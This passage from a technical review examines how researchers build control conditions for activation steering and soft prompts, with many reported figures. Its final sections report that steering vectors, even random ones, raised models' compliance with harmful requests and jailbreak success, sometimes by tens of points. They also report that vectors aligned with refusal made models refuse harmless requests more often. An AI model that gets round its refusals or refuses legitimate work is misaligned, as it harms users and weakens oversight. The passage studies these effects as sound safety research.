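Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied such controls to six larger models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested whether models are especially sensitive to the directions researchers use for steering, rather than repeating the test on autoencoder errors. They turned an activation towards one direction until the later layers changed by a set amount, then did the same for another direction and for mixtures of the two. If the model is not especially sensitive to either direction, the turning points form an ellipse, with an exponent p of 2. If it is especially sensitive to both, the activation must turn further towards a mixture to produce the same change, and p exceeds 2. Directions built from contrasting pairs of texts gave p of about 2.3, while isotropic directions and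 principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave about 2. This is evidence that contrastive directions differ from noise in kind as well as in strength, although the main experiments perturbed only an early layer, on prompts of five tokens.

One paper's strictest control was the average of 30 differences between randomly paired texts. A steering vector is usually computed the same way, but from pairs that all differ in the same concept. An average of many independent differences tends towards a normal distribution, so this control should behave much like a covariance-matched random draw.

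### Controls that contain the steering vector

A control can also resemble the steering vector too closely. A label-shuffled control starts from the same paired examples as the steering vector, such as a sycophantic answer and an honest one. The researcher reverses the difference within each pair with probability one half, then averages the differences as before. This keeps the examples and the procedure and is meant to remove only the meaning. Luo and colleagues compared 320 of these vectors with isotropic vectors and with random mixtures of the eight leading principal components. The steering vector had an effect of 4.23 on their score.

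| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

All four of the shuffled vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close copies of it. This happens because the differences between paired examples tend to lie along a common line. Reversing some of them at random changes which way the average points, but not the line itself. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the steering vector rescaled to length one, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

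A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not solve the problem. For this steering vector A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 sets of activations from two related model series, simulated shuffling gave standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.92.

Luo and colleagues point out that this overlap does not in itself invalidate a significance test based on shuffling. It does make a failed test harder to interpret, since a steering vector may fail to stand out only because the controls contain so much of it. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the test. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

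An average can hide the overlap between the effects of steering vectors and those of their controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the two at 109 settings, covering seven behaviours and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the isotropic and label-shuffled controls both averaged close to zero. But the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its isotropic controls at 96% of settings, and the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls at only 72%. Shuffled vectors point towards the target about as often as away from it, so their effects cancel in the average and show up only in the spread. These percentiles are rough because there were only 20 draws per setting.

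### Random vectors are not inert

In some experiments, a random vector of moderate length has almost no effect, as the geometry might suggest. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that random vectors left a score for the use of analogies at about 3.22, while a steering vector of the same norm raised it to 3.94.

In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, random steering raised compliance from 0% to the 1% to 13% mentioned earlier. The study drew 1,000 random directions per model. Its first version reported higher average rates, between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the type of request. The automatic judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text should not have inflated the rates.

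They also steered with sparse autoencoder directions that represented ordinary, harmless concepts. In the first version, these directions raised compliance by only 2 to 4 percentage points more than random ones did with the same model, layer and strength. In that version's larger comparison, random directions averaged 17% on Llama-3-8B and interpretable ones 11% on Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison cannot show which kind of direction is more harmful, because the random vectors were added a third of the way through the network and the interpretable ones two thirds of the way, and the effect of random steering varied strongly with the layer.

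Korznikov and colleagues used vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation, which helps to explain why the vectors had any effect. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding one twice as long gives a sum about √5, or 2.24, times the original length and turns the activation by about 63°. Most language models rescale activations before each layer uses them, which would leave the original content with less than half its former weight. A random vector one fifth as long as the activation would turn it by only about 11°. The norm of a steering vector is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the typical norm of the activations at that layer.

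*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that random vectors as long as an anger vector had no visible effect on the kind of text GPT-2-XL wrote, but random vectors ten times as long clearly changed it. In a separate comparison, random vectors changed the output tokens more than the anger vector did. A control of equal length can therefore be more or less disruptive than the steering vector.

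An isotropic random vector v is exactly as likely as its opposite, −v. If the model responded in proportion to the vector, the two effects would cancel, and the average effect of many such vectors would be zero. An average well away from zero therefore means that disruption itself moves the score, whatever the vector's direction. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, isotropic vectors averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. Compliance that starts at 0% is an extreme case, because it can only increase.

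A single random vector can make a steering effect look larger or smaller than it is. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this control, the steering vector raised the share by 23.7 points and its opposite lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the steering vector raised it by 17.1 points and its opposite lowered it by 24.4, so which effect looks larger depends on the baseline. In *GEMS* (2026), random vectors put through the same procedure as the steering vectors made the target words more likely in 10% to 76% of cases, depending on the draw and the condition, compared with an average of 77% for the steering vectors.

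*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used the same five random vectors for every question and answer format within each comparison, and found that its averages barely depended on which random vector it subtracted. Keeping the vectors fixed is good practice because differences between formats then cannot come from different random draws.

### Separating angle from norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If h is the activation, v has length one and θ is the angle between them, then

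‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α‖h‖ cos θ + α².

For a random vector, cos θ is close to zero. A steering vector may have a sizeable cosine with the activations, and then an addition of equal length has a different effect on each. Here is what happens to an activation of length 1 when the added vector has length 0.5:

| Cosine between activation and added vector | New length | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical of random vectors) | 1.12 | 27° |
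| 0.5 | 1.32 | 19° |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 30° |

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied changes in the angle and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from activations. For one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier was right 92.5% of the time with full activations, 92.4% with activations rescaled to length one, and 53.4% with only their lengths. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so almost all the information about these concepts was in the angle.

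Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations to a fixed angle and varied only their length. With strong steering, at a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, perplexity on ordinary text rose to 152 times its normal level. Lengthening the activations by 20% reduced this to 84 times, while the average gain on the steering tasks changed by only 1.4 points. At a cosine of 0.3, the extra length made almost no difference. Length therefore mainly affects whether the model stays coherent under strong steering.

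A control can match both quantities. For each token, the researcher records the angle φ by which steering turned the activation and the length L that resulted, then replaces the original activation with

L (cos φ · h/‖h‖ + sin φ · w),

where w is a random direction of length one, perpendicular to h. Setting L = ‖h‖ gives the pure rotation that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used. They call it "norm-matched" because the activation keeps its norm, whereas the term usually means that two added vectors have equal norms, so readers need to check which one a study intends.

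For methods that steer by rotating activations within a plane, the equivalent control is a plane defined by two random directions. *Angular Steering* (2025) also tried planes that combined one random direction with the steering direction. Steering got worse in most models but remained robust in Qwen2.5-7B, which is unsurprising because those planes still contained the steering direction.

Matching angle and length doesn't guarantee equal disruption. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the part of steered activations unrelated to the concept by 0.2 radians, keeping the overall length and the cosine with the concept fixed. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated it in random directions and by 32% to 43% when they rotated it along principal components. Each figure averages only two cases.

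### Matching by effect

No geometric measure fully captures how much a vector disrupts the model, so a researcher can match the disruption directly. The usual way is to scale each random vector until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence.

For small changes, the divergence caused by adding cv is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

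where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Vectors of equal norm can have very different values of vᵀFv, so equal norm does not mean equal disruption. Once the divergence is equal, the remaining difference in behaviour depends on where the change goes.

Luo and colleagues measured each vector's divergence on neutral prompts over 16 tokens and searched for the strength that brought it to between 0.09 and 0.11. They set the strengths without looking at the target behaviour. Raj measured divergence on 48 prompts about the six behaviours other than the target and accepted a random vector if its divergence was within 10% of the steering vector's.

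In Raj's experiment, the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the divergence-matched controls at 84% of settings, compared with 96% for controls of equal norm. Matching by divergence was therefore a somewhat harder test. Some random vectors never reached the required divergence, including 18% of those for Mistral 7B. If a study drops these vectors, the rest are no longer a random sample of directions.

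Researchers can also hold the change in the target equal and compare the side effects. *FishBack* (2026) did this for vectors that change verb forms. For the same change in verb form, other steering methods caused a median of 1.8 to 3.6 times as much divergence elsewhere as its method did, at the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models.

Steering vectors could also be matched by how much capability they cost the model. Raj limited each steering vector to an accuracy loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks and chose the strength with the largest effect within that limit. A researcher could give random vectors the same limit and the same set of strengths to choose from. But the result would depend on the benchmarks. Steering vectors that met the 3-point limit during selection lowered accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems by 10 points on average,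 although the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

All these methods can hide the effect under study by matching on it. Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse more requests, and the researcher measures divergence on the requests where refusals increase. Most of the divergence then comes from the refusals. Matching it means strengthening the random vector until it changes the answers just as much, which hides that the steering vector needed far less strength. Capability matching has the same problem when capability is the outcome. If the study of reasoning vectors had matched its controls on benchmark accuracy, the matching would have guaranteed that the vectors showed no advantage.

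Measuring divergence on unrelated prompts reduces the problem but may not remove it, because changing one behaviour can change others. Raj found this with steering, where the other behaviours shifted partly in line with how similar their vectors were. Some of the divergence on supposedly unrelated prompts may therefore be part of the intended effect, in which case the matched random vectors are too strong and the test is stricter than it should be.

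It is best to compare steering vectors with random vectors at equal norm and at equal divergence, using several strengths for each. Matching norms requires no judgement about which outputs count as side effects, while matching divergence accounts for some directions disturbing a model more than others. If a steering vector has a larger effect than the random vectors only at equal norm, that may just be because it disturbs the model more relative to its norm. If it has a larger effect only at equal divergence, the random vectors probably get their effect by disrupting the model in general.

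## Learned soft prompts compared with random ones

The obvious control for a soft prompt is to fill the same positions with random vectors. *From Noise to Diversity* (Heejun Kim and colleagues, May 2026, later revised), the study mentioned earlier, found that random vectors often scored as well as trained ones. But a November 2026 study found a very large difference between the two.

### How to draw the random vectors

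Kim's team calculated a single mean μ and a single standard deviation σ over all the numbers in the model's table of token embeddings, then drew each vector from

h ~ N(μ**1**, σ²I),

where **1** is a vector of ones and I is the identity matrix. Every coordinate is thus an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The vectors have about the same size as real token embeddings and favour almost no direction. A random soft prompt consists of L such vectors, and each answer gets a new set.

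The details of the distribution hardly affected accuracy. The study also tried a separate mean and variance for each dimension, and vectors of one fixed length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged between 73.1% and 74.1% under the three schemes, compared with 73.0% with no soft prompt. Scaling the vectors from a quarter to four times their normal size kept accuracy between 73.5% and 74.3%. Such a range would matter a great deal for a steering vector, because scaling it changes the balance between the vector and the existing content it is added to. A soft prompt is probably less sensitive because its vectors stand alone, so the rescaling inside the model removes most of their length.

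The number of vectors mattered more. Up to 32 made no clear difference, but 128 lowered accuracy to 71.1%.

### Why the effect fades

To produce each token, an attention head in the model takes a weighted average over the earlier positions, with weights that add up to one. If w is the total weight on the random vectors, the head's output is

o = (1 − w) · (weighted average over real tokens) + (contribution of the random vectors).

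A larger w therefore dilutes the real content and gives the random vectors more room to alter the output. With L random vectors and n real tokens,

w = L / (L + n·eᵍ).

A position's attention weight is proportional to the exponential of its attention score. The gap g is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score among real tokens, minus the same quantity for the random vectors. If g is zero, a random vector gets as much weight, on average, as a real token. Each new token of the answer raises n, the number of real tokens, while L, the number of random vectors, stays fixed. The random vectors' total share of attention, w, therefore falls unless g falls enough to compensate.

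With 20 random vectors, 150 real tokens and a gap of 2.5, w is about 1.1%. With 600 real tokens, w falls to 0.27% at the same gap, or 0.14% if the gap rises to 3.2. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gap in the shallowest fifth of the layers rose from 2.56 early in the answer to 6.74 near the end. It changed much less in the middle three fifths, and in two of those fifths it ended slightly lower than it began. These averages can't be converted directly into average weights, because the formula applies to each head and token separately.

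Even a small early effect can matter, because the first few tokens often commit the model to one approach to a problem. With random vectors after the question, 22% of the probability for the first token went to tokens outside the model's usual top ten. Accuracy barely changed, at 73.3% with the vectors and 73.9% without them. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 altered the first token's distribution less but cut accuracy to 20.8%. However, a high temperature disturbs the whole answer, while the random vectors' influence fades.

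If random vectors lead the model to try different approaches, using a new set for each attempt should help on hard problems. It did on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Given 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 11 problems at least once with new random vectors and six with ordinary sampling.

The link between this mechanism and single-attempt accuracy is weaker. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Random vectors placed after the question raised average entropy over the first 5% of the answer from 0.133 to 0.194, while those placed before the question raised it only to 0.137. Yet single draws in the two positions gave similar accuracy on MATH-500 (74.2% after, 74.8% before). The study argues that trained soft prompts show a similar early pattern, but the resemblance is loose because their entropies ranged from 0.136 to 0.422.

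### Comparison with three trained methods

The study compared random vectors with three methods for training soft prompts. *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025) introduced Test-Time Steering Vectors (TTSV), which, despite the name, are a soft prompt of 20 vectors placed before the question. TTSV adjusts them on unlabelled test questions to minimise the entropy of the model's output, on the theory that a model is more certain when it uses its relevant abilities. LTPO optimises eight vectors separately for each problem to raise the model's confidence. SoftCoT uses a smaller assistant model and a trained projection to generate four vectors for each problem.

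These are the average accuracies for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, including results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The random column averages five draws of 20 vectors placed after the question, and each trained column averages three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No soft prompt | Random | TTSV | LTPO | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.00 | 74.12 | 72.33 | 74.07 | 72.87 |
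| 1.5B, GSM8K | 85.29 | 84.99 | 84.08 | 84.69 | 84.84 |
| 1.5B, AIME24 | 10.00 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 8.89 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 83.20 | 83.52 | 83.60 | 82.87 | 83.67 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 95.45 | 95.60 | 95.02 | 94.92 | 94.57 |
| 7B, AIME24 | 13.33 | 16.67 | 15.56 | 13.33 | 17.78 |

Random vectors did about as well as trained ones, but the trained ones barely improved on using no soft prompt. On MATH-500, the largest gain from trained vectors was 1.07 points, or about five problems. The differences on AIME24 look bigger only because each problem is worth 3.33 points.

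With so little gain, the comparison can't show where a gain comes from. One might want to calculate the share of the trained prompt's benefit that random vectors reproduce:

share = [B(rand) − B(none)] / [B(opt) − B(none)],

where B is now accuracy. For TTSV and the smaller model on MATH-500, this is 1.12 divided by −0.67, or −167%, which is meaningless. A researcher should establish that the trained prompt beats no prompt before asking whether a random one does the same.

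The study's main comparison also selected the number of vectors for the random control from 10, 15 and 20, separately for each model and benchmark, which the paper acknowledges as a selection effect. One version of the comparison also took the best of three positions, using single draws. In that version, random vectors scored 75.2% on MATH-500 and 20.0% on AIME24 for the smaller model, compared with 74.1% and 13.3% in the table above.

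### Replacing and scrambling the trained vectors

The follow-up tests avoid this problem because they keep the number and position of the vectors that each trained method uses. One test replaces all the trained vectors with random draws. Another permutes the coordinates within each trained vector, which keeps its norm and its set of values but changes its direction. These are the results on MATH-500:

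| Model and method | Trained | Replaced with random | Coordinates permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TTSV | 72.33 | 75.13 | 71.93 |
| 1.5B, LTPO | 74.07 | 73.80 | 74.00 |
| 1.5B, SoftCoT | 72.87 | 73.67 | 74.80 |
| 7B, TTSV | 83.60 | 82.13 | 82.13 |
| 7B, LTPO | 82.87 | 82.87 | 83.20 |
| 7B, SoftCoT | 83.67 | 82.53 | 83.67 |

Neither test consistently lowered the smaller model's accuracy. For the larger model, replacement lowered accuracy by 1.47 points with TTSV and 1.14 with SoftCoT. Both drops were more than three times the standard deviation across runs, so training may well have contributed something. But the scores after replacement were below the 83.20 the model scored without a soft prompt, so the trained vectors may just do less harm than random ones rather than help.

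The two tests are useful together because replacement can change the vectors' lengths as well as their content, while permutation preserves their lengths. The study also shuffled the order of the trained vectors. This is a weaker test because each vector stays intact, so a model that doesn't depend on their order could still use everything in them. At 7B, the scores after shuffling were 83.47 for TTSV, 82.67 for LTPO and 82.93 for SoftCoT.

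Each condition had only three runs, and similar averages do not prove that nothing was lost. Proving that would take an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change, as Lu, Li and Bian (2026) found in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* They tested LatentChem, a chemistry model that generates ten vectors for each molecule before it answers. When they gave the model another molecule's vectors, only 16.5% of its descriptions stayed identical, but their average score changed by −0.0024 (95% confidence interval −0.0086 to 0.0035). Blocking access to the vectors changed the average by −0.0949. The interval is much more informative than two similar averages would be, because it compares the same molecules under both conditions.

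Lu and colleagues also tried Gaussian vectors, which kept between 97.5% and 100.8% of the original score across seven tasks. They fitted the Gaussian to the learned vectors, with a separate mean and variance for every position and coordinate. The samples therefore kept whatever the learned vectors had in common, so this is not another case of random vectors matching learned ones. Setting all the vectors to zero cut the description score to 0.0815, compared with 0.1564 when every molecule received the learned vectors' average. This shows that the shared content mattered and that only the content specific to each molecule was dispensable. A Gaussian fitted to the embedding table would have removed both kinds of content.

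### What overtraining shows

If scrambling a soft prompt changes nothing, the model may be ignoring it. To check, *From Noise to Diversity* trained TTSV and SoftCoT again with a learning rate 1,000 times higher. On MATH-500, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 72.33% to 4.20% with TTSV and from 72.87% to 30.60% with SoftCoT. The SoftCoT result had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs. The study did not repeat the test on the larger model.

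The model clearly responds to vectors in these positions, since bad ones can ruin its answers, but the test doesn't show that good ones could improve them. The high learning rate may also have made the vectors much longer than the fourfold range that the study found harmless for random ones. Testing random vectors of the same length would show whether direction or length caused the collapse. A better check of the whole procedure would use a soft prompt known to help and confirm that replacement and permutation each remove the benefit.

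### A large gain that may come from formatting

Kang and colleagues reported much larger gains from TTSV on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 39.4% to 68.4% for the 1.5B version.

In *From Noise to Diversity*, random vectors produced gains nearly as large on the same two models, raising accuracy from 52.2% to 69.4% and from 34.4% to 61.6%. The starting scores were low because the researchers had wrapped each question in a chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, and these base models were not trained to use one. Without the template or random vectors, the models scored 72.2% and 61.4%, so the random vectors recovered roughly the accuracy lost to the template. With the correct format, putting random vectors after the question lowered accuracy to 55.6% and 54.6%.

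Kang and colleagues' starting scores are closer to the scores with the wrong template than to the scores without it. Some of TTSV's gain may therefore come from the same kind of repair, although the two studies could differ in other ways. Training TTSV and drawing random vectors on the same base model, with and without the template, would show whether it does. Kim's team ran the trained methods only on the instruction-tuned models, which had little room to improve.

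### A trained soft prompt that random vectors did not match

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts to reproduce what a model had learned from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The teacher was the model after this training and the student was the same model before it. They collected the teacher's correct answers, froze the student, and trained a soft prompt P to minimise the average of

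−(1/|y|) Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer and |y| is its number of tokens. The soft prompt thus makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

They examined one of these prompts closely, a set of 256 vectors for mathematics on a 20-billion-parameter model. The student and teacher read the same answers to 100 held-out questions, and the researchers compared their predictions at every token. The share of the gap that an altered student A closes is

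G = 1 − KL(T‖A) / KL(T‖S),

where T is the teacher and S is the unaltered student.

| Added to the student | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt after 40 of its 180 training updates | 78% |
| Its random starting point | 2% |
| Instruction to check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify the work | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |
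| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The soft prompt before training is a good control because it has the same number of vectors as the trained prompt, in the same place. Each vector began as the embedding of a randomly sampled token, so this control amounts to inserting 256 random tokens. It is also unusually close to the trained prompt, since training turned the vectors by less than 3 degrees. A further control would move each vector as far as training did, but in a random direction, to test whether the direction of such a small movement matters or only its size.

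The trained prompt also raised the student's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 76.53 to 89.67, close to the teacher's 90.21. Zhang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which inflates the result, but not by enough to explain a 13-point gain. In an earlier run, the best checkpoint recovered 92.6% of the teacher's gain and the last one 85.7%. In a separate experiment with four prompts for different subjects, they used only final checkpoints, and the average score still rose from 50.41 to 65.38.

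### Why the two studies disagree

The number of vectors can't be the main reason. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, eight trained vectors, the same number LTPO uses, recovered 74% of the teacher's gain, or about 10 points. Even two vectors recovered half of it.

The training objective is a more likely reason. TTSV and LTPO reward the model for being confident, and a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. Distillation instead supplies thousands of worked solutions from a better model. It also had far more room to help, because the student started nearly 14 points behind a teacher it could learn to imitate. The instruction-tuned models in the other study had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and there is no evidence that any soft prompt of that kind could have improved them much.

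The studies also differ in what they measured. Kim's team measured accuracy, while the 86.8% is similarity to the teacher's predictions, which is almost exactly what the distillation training optimises. An instruction to check one's work might raise accuracy without making the student write like the teacher, and so would barely raise the similarity score. Zhang and colleagues report only similarity, not accuracy, for the random starting point and the instructions. In the chemistry study, by contrast, a written instruction recovered 57% of the score lost when the model had no access to its vectors, because much of that loss came from how the model laid out its answers.

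The trained prompt also seems to work differently from random vectors. It kept 80% of its effect when only the answer tokens could attend to it, compared with 33% when only the input tokens could. Different answer tokens got different information from it. When every answer token received the same average of that information at one early layer, the share of the effect it kept fell from 80% to 28%. The benefit was averaged over whole answers, many of them long, so it can't have been confined to the first few tokens. The attention formula allows a lasting effect because training can raise the vectors' attention scores, which lowers g and would offset the growth of n. Nobody has yet measured g for a distilled prompt.

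These findings come from one soft prompt with one random start, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Still, the gap between 2% and 86.8% is hard to attribute to chance, and it refutes any general claim that soft prompts work only because they add vectors to the input. The results from Kim's team support the narrower conclusion that, for three training methods on two models already good at mathematics, the learned content made little or no measurable difference to accuracy.

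## Measuring the targeted change and not general disruption

The two soft-prompt studies measured different outcomes, and that choice can determine whether an optimised prompt beats its control. Some measures are undirected, such as the share of answers that change or the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after. These register any change, while a directed measure registers only movement towards the stated target. A prompt that simply breaks the model changes nearly every answer, so it scores very well on an undirected measure.

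Suppose a researcher searches for a prompt that makes a model answer "no", then tests both that prompt and random text of the same length on 100 questions.

| | Nothing added | Optimised prompt | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| "No" (the target) | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Answers changed | – | 30 | 60 |
| Change in "no" answers | – | +30 | 0 |

The optimised prompt turned 30 "yes" answers into "no". Random text made 40 answers unreadable and swapped ten in each direction. Random text therefore changed twice as many answers as the optimised prompt, but had no effect when measured by "no" answers. Counting every changed answer can also make the search look more effective than it was. If the right-hand column had come from an optimised prompt, and the control had been a mild sentence that changed nothing, the undirected measure would have shown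 an effect of 60 changed answers for the search.

Disruption is harder to spot when the model can only choose between fixed answers, because its output is always readable. A prompt that reduced the model to guessing would turn half of its "yes" answers into "no". The test should therefore include questions that the model already answers with "no". Guessing would turn half of those answers into "yes", while a prompt that pushed the model towards "no" would leave them unchanged.

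Llama-3.3-70B often responds to mildly questionable requests with a clarifying question. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) estimated a direction for this behaviour from half of 100 requests, then removed it from the activations at every layer while the model answered the other half. Removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of the 50 answers, and removing the fitted direction changed all 50, so counting changed answers barely separates the two. But the number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 19 with the random direction and to 9 with the fitted one. With the halves swapped, it stayed at 23 with the random direction and fell to 5 with the fitted one. The number of changed answers is still worth reporting because it shows that the random control affected the model's output.

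### Counting broken outputs separately

A simple safeguard is to put answers that make no sense in a separate category. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, had a judge sort answers to harmful requests as safe, jailbroken or non-comprehensible. Without the third category, broken answers have to be counted as either safe or jailbroken. Counting them as safe, as Korznikov and colleagues did, can make a broken model look safe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports coherence next to the rate of harmful responses at five steering strengths, so readers can see whether a low rate under strong steering comes from refusals or from repeated markers and near-empty text.

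Dropping the broken outputs is riskier because it can raise the measured rate of the target behaviour even when no answer has moved towards it. Suppose 20 of 100 answers show the behaviour without steering, and a strong vector leaves those 20 unchanged but breaks 60 of the others. The rate among readable answers is now 50%. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) filters out incoherent answers but also includes a comparison restricted to steering strengths that degrade fewer than 10% of outputs. This limits the bias because, in the same example, ten broken answers would raise the rate only to 22%.

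Raj compared answers in sets of three, with the steering vector reversed, absent and added, and discarded the whole set if any answer ran on without ending. This kept the comparison matched and removed only 12 of 288 sets. But all 12 came from one model, seven with refusal steered down and five with hallucination steered up, so steering probably caused the answers to run on. A study that drops such answers should report how many occurred in each condition.

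### Testing an unrelated capability

An intervention can make answers worse while leaving them coherent, so researchers should measure an ability that it is not meant to affect. They should do this under both the optimised vector and the random control, at the same layer and strength.

Raj chose each vector's strength under a limit on accuracy loss, then repeated the benchmarks on fresh questions. A vector passed this capability test only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss. With a permitted loss of 1 percentage point, 23 of 24 interventions kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine also passed the capability test. With a permitted loss of 3 points, 40 of 55 met both conditions.

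Some of the failures at the 1-point margin may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose that steering changes 10% of the model's answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy has not changed, but the confidence interval extends about 1.6 points below zero, which exceeds the margin, so the vector fails. The test would need about 3,800 questions for this vector to pass.

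The result also depends on which capability a study tests. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average, as well as the loss on mathematics problems described earlier.

### Reversing the sign

A steering vector that represents the target should have the opposite effect when the researcher subtracts it. General disruption should have roughly the same effect either way. If B(+v) and B(−v) are the scores with the vector added and subtracted, the change splits into two parts:

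directed part = [B(+v) − B(−v)] / 2

undirected part = [B(+v) + B(−v)] / 2 − B(none).

The table applies this to results from Luo and colleagues and from Raj. Luo and colleagues steered a model against sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user says. Raj tested free-form answers, which a judge rated from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | None | Added | Directed part | Undirected part |
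|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy (Luo) | −3.90 | 0 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy (Raj) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal (Raj) | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination (Raj) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The hallucination vector fails the test because adding and subtracting it raised the score equally. The same kind of vector had worked as intended on multiple-choice questions. Raj set the strengths for addition and subtraction separately, so those three rows are approximate.

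The test also helps to interpret the random vectors in Luo and colleagues' experiment, whose effect averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's. Only 4% of the steering vector's effect was undirected, so the 26.5% figure is not the share of that effect due to disruption. How far disruption moves a score may depend on the vector's direction.

Testing several steering strengths is more informative than testing one. Jalal-Kamali tested three in each direction. The share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at the most negative strength to 40% with no steering and 86% at the most positive, while the answers stayed fluent.

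Sign reversal works only if the behaviour can both increase and decrease. If compliance starts at 0%, subtracting a vector cannot lower it, and the formula will wrongly attribute half of any increase to disruption. The expected sign can also be wrong. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 model-concept pairs in which a vector distinguished examples of the concept well, but adding it shifted the model's behaviour in the opposite direction. Researchers should therefore determine the sign using separate data before the test. Text has no sign to reverse, so the nearest equivalent is a prompt optimised for the opposite target.

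### Behaviours that nobody targeted

A vector can pass the sign test and still represent something other than its label. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on prompts in which the user was wrong and on mirrored prompts in which the user was right, using two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so it seems to have made the models contradict the user in general. One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, did better when it gave free-form answers. On 64 facts, human raters found that steering made it state the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and 3.1 points more often when the user was right.

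The safety audit by Li and colleagues shows how large an untargeted effect can be. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits that were not chosen for a connection with refusal, such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. They then sent the models harmful requests, either unaltered or in one of two simple attack templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, the changes were usually below 15 points, but steering one 14-billion-parameter model towards self-awareness raised its compliance from 4% to 42%.

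Li and colleagues traced these changes to the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Attacks succeeded more often with steering vectors that pointed against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. In the five models above 3 billion parameters, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the templates, but in the smallest model it explained 2%.

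To test whether the overlap caused the changes, they removed each vector's component along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v · r)r,

where r is the refusal direction with length one. This reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. Overlap with refusal therefore predicts the effect much better than it accounts for it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the missing component. There is also a problem of size, because removing a component shortens the vector. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the refusal direction would lose 13% of its length, so part of the reduction may come from weaker steering. Rescaling v′ to the original length would remove this ambiguity.

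The audit also counted refusals of harmless requests. A vector aligned with refusal sharply increased them, so some of the apparent gain in safety came from the model refusing more requests in general.

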